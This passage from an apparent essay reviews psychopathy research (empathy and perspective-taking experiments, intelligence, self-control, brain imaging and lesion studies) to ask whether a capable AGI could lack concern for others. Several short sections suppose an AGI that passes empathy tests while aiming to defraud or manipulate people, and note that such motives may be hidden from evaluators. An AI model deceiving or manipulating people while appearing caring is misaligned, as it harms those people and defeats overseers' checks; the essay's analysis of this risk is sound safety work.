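Taking another person's viewpoint may be optional in the same way. In 2018 Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers reported an experiment on 106 men in a high-security prison. Each man saw a picture of a room with dots on its walls and a cartoon avatar facing one wall. On some trials he had to say whether a given number matched the number of dots he could see, and on others the number the avatar could see.

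Suppose there are two dots, one of them behind the avatar, and the man is asked how many he himself can see. The avatar's view is irrelevant, yet most people answer more slowly than they would if the avatar could see both dots. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, and many take it as a sign that people track what others see without intending to. The opposite effect, egocentric interference, is when a person's own view slows their answer about what the avatar sees.

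Men with higher PCL-R scores were less distracted by an avatar's view when reporting their own (altercentric interference), but their own view interfered as usual when they reported the avatar's (egocentric interference). They could still report the avatar's view accurately when asked to. Baskin-Sommers told Medical Xpress (2018) that psychopaths seem to consider other people's thoughts only when it serves a particular goal.

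Berg made this result the centre of his explanation of psychopathic coldness, but a dot-counting task is limited evidence for such a broad explanation, and the task may not involve thinking about minds at all. Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, report that earlier researchers had replaced the avatar with an arrow and got the same interference. An arrow has no point of view, so the avatar may simply draw attention towards one wall. Santos herself raised similar doubts in another 2018 paper, *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos), which used a different task and found equal interference in social and non-social versions.

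If the sceptics are right, the prisoners with high scores may have been less easily drawn by irrelevant cues of any sort. They were not hard to distract in general, because their own view interfered as much as anybody else's. Paying less attention to things outside one's present goal is a different fault from having little interest in other people, and it would suggest a different engineering problem.

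### Larsen's claim that there is no difference

Larsen disputes that people diagnosed with psychopathy are unmoved by what others feel. Cooperman quotes his claim that they perform in empathy experiments in a way "entirely indistinguishable from normal controls." Larsen makes a similar claim about their supposedly shallow emotions, based on measurements of heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity.

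Larsen is right, or nearly right, about some tests, including the eyes test and, generally, tests of what another person believes. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a paper on psychopathy and moral decisions, reports that people with psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task explicitly demands that they take somebody's perspective, and considerably worse when it does not. Larsen's claim fits the first kind of task but does not account for the second.

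He does not always do well even on tasks of the first kind. In *Psychopathy is associated with fear-specific reductions in neural activity during affective perspective-taking* (2020), Deming, Dargis and colleagues showed 94 prisoners scenes that hid one person's face and asked them to work out what that person was feeling. Philip Deming explained in PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective* (2021) that men high in psychopathy had difficulty with fear, happiness and sadness. Their brain activity, however, differed from other prisoners' only for fear. Their difficulty with happiness does not fit the view that psychopaths are simply good at reading people and bad at caring.

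Other results are more favorable to Larsen. A study of women in prison, *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, found no relation between the women's psychopathy scores and how strongly their brains responded to other people's pain. The scores correlated only with differences in how activity in some brain regions varied together.

Meta-analyses, which combine many studies, are a better guide than any one of these experiments. A 2022 meta-analysis by Matthias Burghart and Daniela Mier linked psychopathy to lower empathy and to alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* cites another recent meta-analysis, in which poor empathy was associated particularly with callousness and meanness. This helps explain why results differ so much,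 since a group of prisoners with high total scores will include men like Peter, the car thief, whose score comes mainly from breaking rules.

The evidence supports a modest average difference that depends heavily on the task and on which psychopathic traits people have. Larsen's word "entirely" goes too far, but he is right that a diagnosis does not show that someone is incapable of empathy. Normal scores on every test would not show that people with the diagnosis care about others either, since most of the tests don't measure caring.

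Some of the low empathy in psychopathy may start with a person's trouble with their own emotions. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, studied 315 people from the community and 50 from forensic settings. In both groups, alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings) helped account for the link between psychopathy and low empathy. The researchers measured everything at the same time, so they can't tell which came first.

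### The contrast with autism

If empathy were a single ability, people who seem to lack it should all have roughly the same difficulties. Autistic people sometimes seem cold to others, and Jones and colleagues tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16 to find out whether autistic people resemble psychopaths in any deeper way. The sample included 21 boys with both serious conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits, 23 with conduct problems but without those traits, 21 autistic boys, and a comparison group of 31.

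In one task, the boys heard a story about a girl and a boy who hides some chocolate, and had to say what each character wrongly believed. In another, they watched films of two triangles that moved as if one were tricking the other, for example, and the researchers scored how much each boy described the movements in terms of intentions. The boys also rated how much fear or guilt they would feel in various situations.

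| Average score (maximum) | Callous, with conduct problems | Autistic | Conduct problems only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs (14) | 14.00 | 13.20 | 13.65 | 13.93 |
| Triangles' intentions (20) | 12.26 | 11.19 | 13.16 | 13.75 |
| Own fear (4) | 2.28 | 3.09 | 2.54 | 2.90 |
| Own guilt (4) | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.27 | 3.35 |

The autistic boys did significantly worse than the comparison boys on both tests of understanding, but said they would feel as much fear and guilt. The callous boys had perfect scores on the chocolate story and reported significantly less fear. They also scored lower for guilt, but that difference could be due to chance. When the boys imagined hurting another child to get something they wanted, the callous boys said they would care less than the comparison boys about making the victim feel bad, and more about being the boss. The autistic boys' concern for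 the victim was normal, but the stories told the boys how the victim felt, so they did not have to work it out.

This is some of the best evidence that understanding and concern can fail separately, because each group did well where the other did badly. Ordinary bad behaviour isn't enough to explain the result, since boys with conduct problems but little callousness did not differ significantly from the comparison group.

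The callous boys' understanding may not have been quite as good as it looks. Nearly everybody got close to full marks on the chocolate story, so it could not have revealed a small weakness. On the triangles, the callous boys scored about 1.5 points below the comparison boys, which is more than half the gap between the comparison boys and the autistic boys. This difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 21 callous boys, so it may still be real.

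The autistic side of the contrast is also less settled. According to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, researchers consistently find weaker cognitive empathy in autistic people but disagree about emotional empathy, partly because some measure distress at another's suffering and others measure compassion. Bollen (2023), in *Towards a Clear and Fair Conceptualization of Empathy*, argues that the usual ways of defining and measuring empathy have biased researchers' conclusions about autistic people.

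*Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* (Sun, Lukkarinen and colleagues, 2022) looked for emotional contagion in the brain regions that control and sense the body. It compared 19 psychopathic offenders, 20 autistic men and 19 other men as they saw and heard emotional faces and voices. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, reports that the response was weaker than usual in both groups, but only for laughter and disgust in the autistic men and for almost every expression except crying in the psychopathic offenders. The exception for crying fits poorly with the view that indifference to distress is central to psychopathy, although with groups this small it may not mean much.

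### Empathy tests and an AGI's motives

An empathy test that asks what another person feels prompts the test-taker to work it out, so it measures an ability that psychopaths often have. An AGI that was good at predicting people would presumably pass, whether it wanted to comfort them or defraud them. Likewise, a language model could correctly name the emotions of a character in a story whatever its aims. Training a system to do better on such tests could even make matters worse. Jones and colleagues warn that teaching callous boys to recognise emotions might only make them better manipulators.

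It would be more informative to see what an agent does when nobody has mentioned feelings and kindness would require it to give something up. Even then, its motive might be hard to determine, since a careful agent could be kind to protect its reputation.

Building only agents with automatic perspective-taking, as Berg advises, would not solve the problem either. A chess program automatically considers its opponent's best reply at every move, but never for the opponent's benefit. An AGI could likewise constantly track everyone's beliefs and feelings and use them only to pursue its own goals.

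Byrnes has tentatively suggested that the causation runs the other way. Most people may get into the habit of thinking about other minds because they find it rewarding, while psychopaths find it less rewarding and never form the habit. If he is right, engineers could not make an AGI inclined to empathise just by improving its model of people.

The experiments in which participants were asked to empathise also point to a difference between human psychopaths and the AGI that people fear. Meffert's offenders had some capacity for empathy that they could use when she asked them to. An engineer who copied the social instincts but got their triggers wrong might produce a similar AGI, one that could feel for others but seldom did. An AGI whose reward function contained no such instincts could follow the same instruction only by predicting what an empathetic person would say.

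## Intelligence, self-control and success in people with psychopathic traits

The argument about AGI depends on psychopaths being competent as well as uncaring, and many writers assume they are. The philosopher Monique Wonderly writes that psychopaths usually have no obvious intellectual impairment, can be brilliant and charismatic, and occasionally become rich or powerful. Cleckley listed good intelligence among his criteria, even though his patients failed at nearly everything they tried. Both can be true, because someone can do well on an IQ test and still be unable to wait, plan ahead or stop when he is losing.

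### Intelligence

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite ideas. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people are more likely to exploit others, perhaps because their cleverness protects them from the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that people turn to manipulation because they lack the ability to succeed honestly. The review combined 48 samples, with 10,313 people, and covered psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). None of the three correlated significantly with intelligence, and the average correlations were all between −0.05 and 0.03.

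That meta-analysis left out prisoners and psychiatric patients. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) included them and found a correlation of −0.07 between IQ and total psychopathy scores. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) found almost the same correlation, −0.075, in more than 34,000 people. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone one standard deviation above average in psychopathy will typically score about one point below average in IQ, a difference too small to notice in conversation. Psychopaths as a group are therefore of about average intelligence.

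The total conceals some larger differences between traits. These are the correlations that Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found, with an asterisk on those that are unlikely to be due to chance:

| Psychopathic traits | Full IQ | Verbal IQ | Non-verbal IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 as a whole | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Dealings with people | 0.14* | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Feeling | −0.16* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
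| Factor 2 as a whole | −0.09* | −0.16* | −0.08* |
| Way of life | −0.05 | −0.19* | −0.17* |
| Rule-breaking | −0.12 | −0.18* | −0.20* |

Factor 1 seems unrelated to intelligence only because its two halves cancel out. People who are glib and manipulative score slightly higher than average on intelligence tests, and people who are callous and shallow in emotion score slightly lower. This is awkward for the AI argument, which is about callousness. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that Cleckley credited his patients with good intelligence because they were charming. Michels thinks Cleckley was mostly describing people who put on intellectual airs.

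The figure for charm is uncertain, since it was barely significant and Michels found no relation between these traits and intelligence. The figure for callousness is more consistent but small. Callousness accounts for less than 3% of the variation in IQ, so a great many people can be both callous and intelligent.

O'Boyle and colleagues had wondered whether moderately callous and manipulative people might be more intelligent than average, even if people very high or very low in these traits were not. Michels looked for this pattern in raw data on 966 people from seven studies. A curve fitted the data hardly any better than a straight line, so there was no sign that intelligence peaked at moderate levels of these traits. The correlation in the pooled data was −0.32, which was surprisingly strong because the separate studies mostly gave about −0.1. Pooling can have this effect if, for example,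 the institution with the most psychopathic inmates also has the least educated ones. Michels gives more weight to the meta-analysis, which covers far more studies.

### Planning and holding back

Executive functions are the mental skills people use to control their thoughts and actions, such as planning, switching between tasks, keeping things in mind and holding back a habitual response. Burghart, Schmidt and Mier (2024), in *Executive functions in psychopathy*, combined 50 studies with a total of 5,694 people. They found small deficits in planning and in holding back habitual responses, but these were associated with the lifestyle and antisocial traits. The interpersonal and affective traits were not linked to any deficit, and people with more boldness sometimes performed better.

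It also helps here to separate charm from coldness. *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes several tests given to 811 prisoners. The men had to come up with as many words as they could that began with a given letter, resist the habit of reading (for example, by saying "green" when the word "red" was printed in green ink), and explain proverbs.

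Prisoners with high scores for dealings with people did better on all of these. The results predict that a man with the maximum 8 points for dealings with people will score about 3.6 points higher on the word test than a man with none who is the same age and alike in every other psychopathic trait. That difference is more than a standard deviation. Rule-breakers did worse at holding back the habitual response and at explaining proverbs. Callous and unemotional men had slightly lower estimated scores on every test, though not by enough to rule out chance. A study of 214 violent offenders, *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, linked the same traits to a less efficient strategy in a memory task.

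The quick-wittedness that people notice in psychopaths seems to come from their skill at talking, not their lack of feeling. Someone who felt nothing for anybody but was not a skilled talker would probably not impress anyone.

### A game that gets worse

Burghart and colleagues deliberately left out tasks with rewards and punishments. But Cleckley's patients showed poor judgment mainly when they wanted something, and a person who plans well in a test without rewards or punishments may plan badly when money is at stake.

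In *Response perseveration in psychopaths*, Newman, Patterson and Kosson (1987) used a card game in which the odds worsened as play continued. Suppose, for example, that a winning card pays five cents and a losing card costs five. The chance of losing is one in ten for the first ten cards, two in ten for the next ten, and so on until every card loses. The first ten cards bring in 40 cents on average, and the next ten bring in 30. By the fiftieth card the player is a dollar ahead on average and can expect no further gain. If he plays all hundred cards, he would expect to lose that dollar and another 50 cents.

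In a card game, psychopathic offenders tended to keep playing as the odds turned against them. Psychologists call this response perseveration, which *Abnormal Structural Correlates of Response Perseveration in Individuals With Psychopathy* defines as repeating a response inappropriately after the reward has gone. They did this less when the experimenters forced them to pause before taking another card. A pause doesn't increase intelligence, so the men apparently had the ability to see that they should stop, but did not use it while they were playing.

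In later work, Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997) reported that psychopathic people have trouble avoiding losses mainly in tasks that also let them win money. Newman's explanation is that once they are pursuing a reward, they are less likely to pause and assess the situation. This difficulty is related to passive avoidance learning, which is learning to withhold an action because it has been punished. It also resembles the results of the experiments in which psychopathic offenders could empathise or take another person's view when told to, but did so less when left to themselves.

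Not everyone with a high psychopathy score has this trouble. Smith, Arnett and Newman (1992) describe experiments in which psychopaths' difficulty waiting for a reward depended on how anxious they were. They also found no difference between psychopaths and other offenders on standard tests for brain damage.

An engineer could easily build the forced pause into a machine, and an agent that plans would recalculate the odds before each card anyway. If recklessness in human psychopaths is largely a failure to stop and think, it is one of the first faults that the builders of an AGI would remove, simply to make the system useful, but removing it would not make the system care about other people.

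### Carelessness about oneself

The philosopher Gary Watson points out in *Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits* (2013) that psychopaths, though often called selfish, typically neglect their own interests as well as other people's. Max, the boxer among Cleckley's patients, schemed his way to parole and then promptly got into a bar fight, which selfishness alone doesn't explain.

Watson explores the idea that psychopaths' carelessness about other people and about their own future has a single cause, which is that they cannot step back from their impulses and judge them. Somebody who feels like hitting a stranger has a moral reason not to, because it would hurt the stranger, and a prudential one, because he might go back to prison. Neither reason can influence what he does unless he can stop to consider whether to act on the impulse.

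Some experimental evidence fits this. *Psychopaths Are Impaired in Social Exchange and Precautionary Reasoning* used a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether anyone has broken a rule. Some rules were about cheating, such as "if you take the benefit, you must pay for it". Others were about danger, such as a requirement to wear protection when handling a hazardous substance. Psychopathic prisoners did worse on both than matched non-psychopathic prisoners. The first kind of rule protects other people and the second protects oneself, so the trouble with both may have a common cause. But the study can't show that the cause was an inability to step back from impulses, and solving a card puzzle is very different from dealing with a real situation in a bar.

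If Watson's hypothesis is right, human psychopathy is a poor model for a dangerous AGI, because the fault that makes psychopaths uncaring also makes them incompetent. An AGI with the same fault would ruin its own plans as often as Cleckley's patients ruined theirs.

There are two problems with that conclusion. First, Watson assumes that the standard profile of the psychopath is largely correct, but that profile combines traits that often occur separately. Daniel, the swindler, is cold but not impulsive, so an inability to resist his impulses doesn't explain his coldness. Second, stepping back from an impulse is different from stepping back from a goal. A planning agent could have all the prudence that Max lacked, rejecting every action that would later harm its own interests, and still never ask whether what it wants is worth the harm it does to others.

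### Successful psychopaths

Psychologists use the phrase "successful psychopath" for people like Daniel before his arrest. Success can mean anything from staying out of prison to running a company. Michels names Paul Babiak and Robert Hare among those who have argued that psychopaths can reach powerful positions, but sees no convincing evidence that people with dark traits do get ahead. He thinks it is a mistake to ask how psychopaths manipulate others so well without being unusually clever, because the question assumes that they do it well, when they may only want to manipulate people.

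The evidence from ordinary workplaces supports Michels. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) drew on 245 samples with nearly 44,000 people and found that job performance tended to fall as psychopathy rose. Psychopathic employees were also more likely to do things like steal from their employer or abuse their colleagues.

On the other hand, O'Boyle and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which boldness predicted better performance by American presidents. Boldness also correlated positively with IQ (0.15) in the meta-analysis by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues. But a president can be calm and assertive without being callous, and psychologists disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy. We can therefore learn little from success that comes from boldness about what happens when a competent person stops caring.

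It also matters how a callous person comes to be self-controlled. He may never have been impulsive, or he may have learned restraint because his impulsiveness kept getting him into trouble. If he learned it that way, he might go on to obey the law purely out of self-interest. Researchers can't distinguish these histories by comparing prisoners with executives at a single point in time. They would have to follow the same callous teenagers for years and see whose self-control improved.

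### What prisons and boardrooms leave out

Most of what is known about psychopathy comes from people who were caught. Suppose there are a thousand callous people, half of them impulsive and half self-controlled, so that callousness has no connection with impulsiveness at all. The impulsive ones are much more likely to go to prison, and the self-controlled ones are more likely to be promoted:

| | Callous and impulsive | Callous and self-controlled |
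|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 500 | 500 |
| In prison | 200 | 20 |
| In senior management | 1 | 10 |

(The numbers are invented.)

Neither prisoners nor senior managers are representative of callous people in general, so accurate counts in either group can lead to wrong conclusions. A psychologist who works in the prison will find that ten out of eleven callous people are impulsive, and may conclude that lack of concern goes with lack of control. A colleague who studies senior managers will find that ten out of eleven callous people are self-controlled, and may conclude that callous people are disciplined and effective. The second psychologist also cannot tell whether callousness helped the managers, because the sample leaves out the callous people who failed. Some of the managers may have succeeded despite being callous.

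The PCL-R also selects for poor self-control, because even a person with full marks for Factor 1, promiscuity and short marriages needs another 10 points for impulsive, irresponsible or criminal conduct to reach the usual cut-off. Researchers who compare prisoners above and below the cut-off have therefore made this selection before they test anyone.

Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the relation between Factor 2 and non-verbal IQ depended on where researchers had recruited people. The correlation was −0.24 in clinical samples, −0.13 in prisons and similar institutions, and 0.03 in the community. But the result for total psychopathy did not differ significantly by place of recruitment, and there were too few studies to check the emotional traits separately.

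Callous people inside and outside prison are hard to compare because researchers rarely measure them in the same way. Prison studies mostly use the PCL-R and community studies mostly use questionnaires, so Burghart and colleagues could not separate the effect of the sample from the effect of the measure. One of the exceptions in their collection, a 2001 study by Ishikawa and colleagues, used the PCL-R with men living in the community, but it contributed only 39 of the 5,694 participants.

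### The callous and self-controlled

People who are callous but not impulsive are the closest human model for a capable AGI without concern for others, but psychologists know less about them than about other people with psychopathic traits. They seldom go to prison or seek treatment, and Cleckley set aside the few he met as incomplete cases.

Callousness is only weakly related to intelligence, and the clearest problems with self-control are associated with other traits. This evidence is enough to show that a person can care very little about others and still think well, which is a modest version of the first premise. It does not support the idea that not caring makes anyone more capable.

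The human evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that concern for others can be removed from a mind without changing anything else. Callous people do slightly worse on tests of verbal and non-verbal intelligence, and nobody knows why. The cause may be worse schooling or more neglectful parents, rather than callousness itself. But a child who takes little pleasure in other people may also attend to them less, and so learn less from them. An AGI without social instincts might have the same problem if it had to learn about the world from human teachers. One that learned mainly from text, or whose programmers rewarded curiosity directly, might not have it at all.

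## What brain scans and brain injuries show

Neuroscientists have often explained psychopathy as a fault in one part of the brain. If they are right, concern for others depends on a component that can fail while the rest of the mind keeps working.

Researchers mainly suspect that psychopathy involves faults in two brain regions. The amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, helps people learn about threats and respond to emotional signals. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps people value outcomes and choose between them. In the standard account, a psychopath's amygdala responds too weakly and the vmPFC gives too little weight to other people's suffering. Blair built a theory of psychopathy on these two regions. In 2006 the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl proposed a wider fault in the paralimbic system, a set of connected regions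 that also includes the insula and the cingulate cortex.

*Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) traces the suspicion that the frontal lobes are involved in psychopathy back to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character reportedly changed after an iron bar went through his head. In the 1970s doctors began to call such changes "pseudopsychopathy". Researchers later gave the same tests to psychopaths and to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). In one, participants had to abandon a choice that was no longer rewarded. The two groups made similar mistakes, though these could have different causes.

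Since about 2000, researchers have been able to check the standard picture with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Structural MRI measures the size and shape of brain regions. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of which regions are active while someone does a task.

### Counting the null results

Deming and colleagues collected 101 MRI studies of adults and looked at three neighbouring regions: the vmPFC; the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps people notice errors and control their responses; and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), which is active when people think about themselves or others. The studies contained 1,573 tests of whether psychopathy went with a difference in one of these regions, and 85.4% of the tests found no statistically significant difference. Of the 77 studies of brain activity, 33 found no significant difference in any of these tests.

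The significant results also disagreed about the direction of the difference. These are the numbers of tests in the studies of brain activity:

| Region | Less active with more psychopathy | No significant difference | More active with more psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC | 34 | 406 | 15 |
| Anterior cingulate | 45 | 361 | 28 |
| dmPFC | 34 | 368 | 31 |
| Total | 113 | 1,135 | 74 |

Of these tests, 350 concerned only the interpersonal and affective traits, which matter most to the AI argument. Their results were no clearer, with 309 null, 26 showing less activity and 15 showing more.

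The significant results were also scattered. Researchers had reported 14 points in the vmPFC where people with higher total psychopathy scores had less activity. When Deming and colleagues plotted these points on a standard map of the brain, only four fell mainly inside the vmPFC.

The evidence linking psychopathy to the amygdala was little stronger. Deming, Heilicher and Koenigs had published a similar review of amygdala research in 2022, and at least 76.5% of the findings on the region's activity and volume were null.

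Scientific reviews of brain-imaging research on psychopathy have underreported null results. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) compared 38 structural MRI studies of psychopathy with 45 articles that reviewed such research. In the original studies, 507 of 791 results (64.1%) were null, compared with 90 of 1,001 (9%) in the reviews. Larsen reports in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* that 19 of the 45 reviews mentioned no null results.

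The reviews underreported null results even for an important region, the amygdala. The original studies contained 13 results on the amygdala. Six (46%) were null, four showed a smaller amygdala, one showed a larger one, and two showed more complicated differences. Because many reviews cited the same studies, they mentioned amygdala findings 116 times, but only three of those mentions (2.6%) were of null results. Larsen cites a later count, from 2022, in which about 70% of the structural results on the amygdala were null.

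Fifteen of the reviews made recommendations for the courts or for treating offenders, and all fifteen concluded that psychopathy has a basis in the brain. Jalava and colleagues found these reviews no more accurate than the others.

Jalava and colleagues inferred some of the null results in this count. They counted a region as a null when researchers named it in their introduction but never mentioned it in their results. Some of these inferences may be wrong, but such errors could hardly explain a gap between 64% and 9%. Jalava, Griffiths and Larsen also worked on the 2024 audit, so the two audits are not independent. However, the 2024 data are public, so anyone can check that audit.

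### What a null result can mean

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A real effect can easily fall short of that threshold in a small study, so a null result does not show that there is no difference.

Suppose psychopathy scores really do have a correlation of 0.2 with activity in some region, and a laboratory scans 50 prisoners. The correlation among those 50 will be higher or lower than 0.2 by luck, and it has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. The chance of that is only about 28%. If a hundred laboratories ran this study, around 72 would find nothing, although the effect was real in every case. The chance of a significant result, which statisticians call power, rises with the size of the effect and the number of participants:

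| Participants | True correlation 0.1 | True correlation 0.2 | True correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 7% | 14% | 27% |
| 50 | 11% | 28% | 56% |
| 123 | 20% | 60% | 92% |

The first and last rows match the audit of vmPFC activity. The smallest third of those studies averaged 22 participants, and 93.6% of their tests were null. The largest third averaged 123 participants, and 81.7% of their tests were null. If the true correlation were 0.2, only about 40% of the tests in the larger studies should have been null. A correlation of 0.1 predicts about 93% and 80%, which fits both groups much better. Psychopathy would then account for 1% of the variation between people in vmPFC activity.

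The true correlation could be higher than this estimate, because studies that search the whole brain use stricter thresholds and are more likely to miss real effects. It could also be lower, because researchers and journals prefer to publish positive findings.

Low statistical power cannot explain why so many results point in opposite directions. If the true correlation were −0.2 and every study had 50 participants, only about one significant result in 700 would be positive. In the audit, 74 of the 187 significant results on brain activity were positive. The largest studies of vmPFC activity also disagreed, with 25% finding less activity in people with higher total scores and 20% finding more.

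Still, chance alone does not explain all the significant results. If psychopathy were unrelated to activity in these regions, about 66 of the 1,322 tests should have been significant by chance, but nearly three times as many were. Some of the excess may come from laboratories that tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result.

Some of the inconsistency may also reflect real differences that depend on the task. The prisoners whom Decety and colleagues scanned responded weakly when they imagined somebody else's injury, but not when they imagined their own, so a review that ignores the task will find effects in both directions. The type of psychopath may matter too. A study that groups Daniel, the cold swindler, with Peter, the impulsive car thief, may cancel out opposite differences. Deming and colleagues consider these possibilities, but say the simplest explanation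 may be that psychopathy has no consistent profile in the brain.

### The case for a difference

One pattern in the audits did favour the standard picture. When the task involved empathy, three of eight studies found less vmPFC activity in people with higher total psychopathy scores, compared with 13% of studies overall. One would expect a difference on these tasks if psychopathy affected the response to other people's feelings. However, three of the ten studies that used empathy tasks came from one research group, which probably scanned some prisoners more than once.

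The two main meta-analyses of brain activity in psychopathy contradict each other, even though pooling studies should make a weak signal easier to detect. *A view behind the mask of sanity* (Poeppl, Donges and colleagues, 2018) found less activity in the right amygdala and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) combined 25 studies and found more activity in both regions. It found less activity in part of the anterior cingulate, but replicated none of the earlier findings.

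The two teams used different methods and chose different studies. Deming and Koenigs included only studies that had searched the whole brain, and so left out 68 that had looked at particular regions, often the amygdala. Researchers who examine only the amygdala have a better chance of detecting a small difference there, but they are also tempted to publish only if they find one. Both meta-analyses worked from the locations of significant results, so studies that found nothing contributed no locations. This method can show where positive findings cluster, but it gives little information about how often researchers fail to get one.

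Defenders have firmer evidence from structural research. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues, 2025) compared 39 German offenders who scored at least 20 on the PCL-R with 39 men recruited through advertisements. The offenders' brains were 1.45% smaller on average. Among the offenders, those with higher Factor 2 scores, which reflect impulsive and antisocial behaviour, had smaller volumes in several structures deep in the brain, including parts of the thalamus and brainstem. These Factor 2 findings survived a correction for the large number of regions tested, but no findings for Factor 1 did.

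The study by Pieperhoff and colleagues supports the claim that people like Peter have different brains. It offers little support for the idea that Daniel's coldness comes from a visibly damaged region, and the researchers suggest that some Factor 1 traits may not reflect damage or dysfunction. The overall difference in brain size is hard to interpret because they had not matched the offenders and the other men for intelligence or drug use. Larsen argues that drugs, medication and head injuries could explain many of the differences that scans find.

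Studies of young people seem more consistent, at least for the amygdala. *Youth with conduct problems may have diminished activity in brain areas* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a review of 23 studies of young people with conduct problems. These young people generally had less activity in the amygdala, especially when they looked at pictures meant to arouse negative emotions. Young people may be easier to study in one respect, because they have had less time to damage their brains with alcohol and drugs.

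But conduct problems are not the same as callousness. In the young people with callous traits, the review found lower activity in the fusiform gyrus, which helps people recognise faces. This might mean they paid less attention to the faces they saw. *Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits in adolescence* (Nelson Aguiar, Vitacco and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier imaging findings on both had been inconsistent.

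### Gage and later patients

Scans may show that callous people have an unusual ventromedial prefrontal cortex without showing that it made them callous. Brain injuries can give better evidence of cause. If a kind person becomes callous soon after losing this region, the injury is the likely cause.

Phineas Gage is the most famous example. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull, and he survived with his speech, memory and intelligence apparently intact. His friends had known him as responsible and well-mannered, but afterwards they reportedly found him so disrespectful and unreliable that they hardly recognised him.

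The evidence for this is thin. Gage's doctor, John Harlow, published his full account of the change in 1868, eight years after Gage died, and Deming and colleagues warn that reports of it were anecdotal. After his injury, Gage spent several years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which is hard to do without some self-control. Even if every story about him were true, they would show that he was rude and impulsive, but would be much weaker evidence that he had stopped caring what happened to people.

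Doctors have since described better-documented cases. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient known as EVR, a happily married father of two and a community leader. Surgeons removed a tumour that had damaged the lower and middle parts of both his frontal lobes. He then lost respect for social conventions, and his personality changed profoundly.

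Experiments on groups of patients suggest that vmPFC damage can weaken concern itself. Scheffer and colleagues describe one in which people overheard a stranger talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person. People without vmPFC damage gave more to a stranger they believed was suffering, but patients with the damage did not. This is better evidence about caring than most scans provide, because participants had to give up money to be kind.

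But such patients may fail to help for a different reason from psychopaths. In their own experiment, Scheffer and colleagues tested whether 13 patients with vmPFC damage avoided empathy when they had a choice. On each of 40 turns, the patients picked one of two decks of cards before seeing a picture of a child refugee. With one deck, they had to focus on what the child was feeling, and with the other, they had to describe the child's appearance.

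The patients chose to think about the child's feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 37% for people with no brain damage. These differences were not significant. The groups also did not differ on a second task, which involved imagining another person's reaction to a picture.

Earlier experiments showed that people with vmPFC damage have trouble recognising emotions and have weaker physical responses to pictures of other people in pain. These patients may therefore be willing to empathise but bad at it, whereas psychopathic offenders seem able to empathise when asked but seldom do so unprompted. If so, "pseudopsychopathy" is an apt name for the patients' condition, because the same unkind behaviour would have nearly opposite causes in the two groups.

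That contrast is tentative. With 13 patients, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference, and the researchers did not test how well these patients could empathise. Choosing a deck was also easier than comforting somebody in real life, where such patients often do worse than in a laboratory.

### Damage in infancy

All of these patients were adults when their brains were injured, and had already learned how to treat people. An injury in infancy might do more harm, because it could prevent that learning.

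In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. A car had run over one, and surgeons had removed a brain tumour from the other. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, yet they lied, stole, neglected their own children and showed little remorse. They also reasoned about moral problems like young children, whereas people injured as adults can usually still explain why an action is wrong.

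This is probably the closest medicine has come to a case in which one part of the brain fails and concern for others disappears. But there were only two patients, and nobody can know how they would have turned out without the damage. Their offences were also impulsive and their lies easy to see through, so they resembled Cleckley's self-defeating patients more than the capable planner in the AI argument.

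The difference between early and late damage makes sense if social instincts work like the reward function in Byrnes's scheme. A fault present from the beginning could stop concern for others from developing, while the same fault in an adult might leave much of that concern in place, because the adult has already learned to value other people. Builders who tested a trained AGI by switching off its sympathy reward for a week might therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that the reward had never mattered.

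### Living without an amygdala

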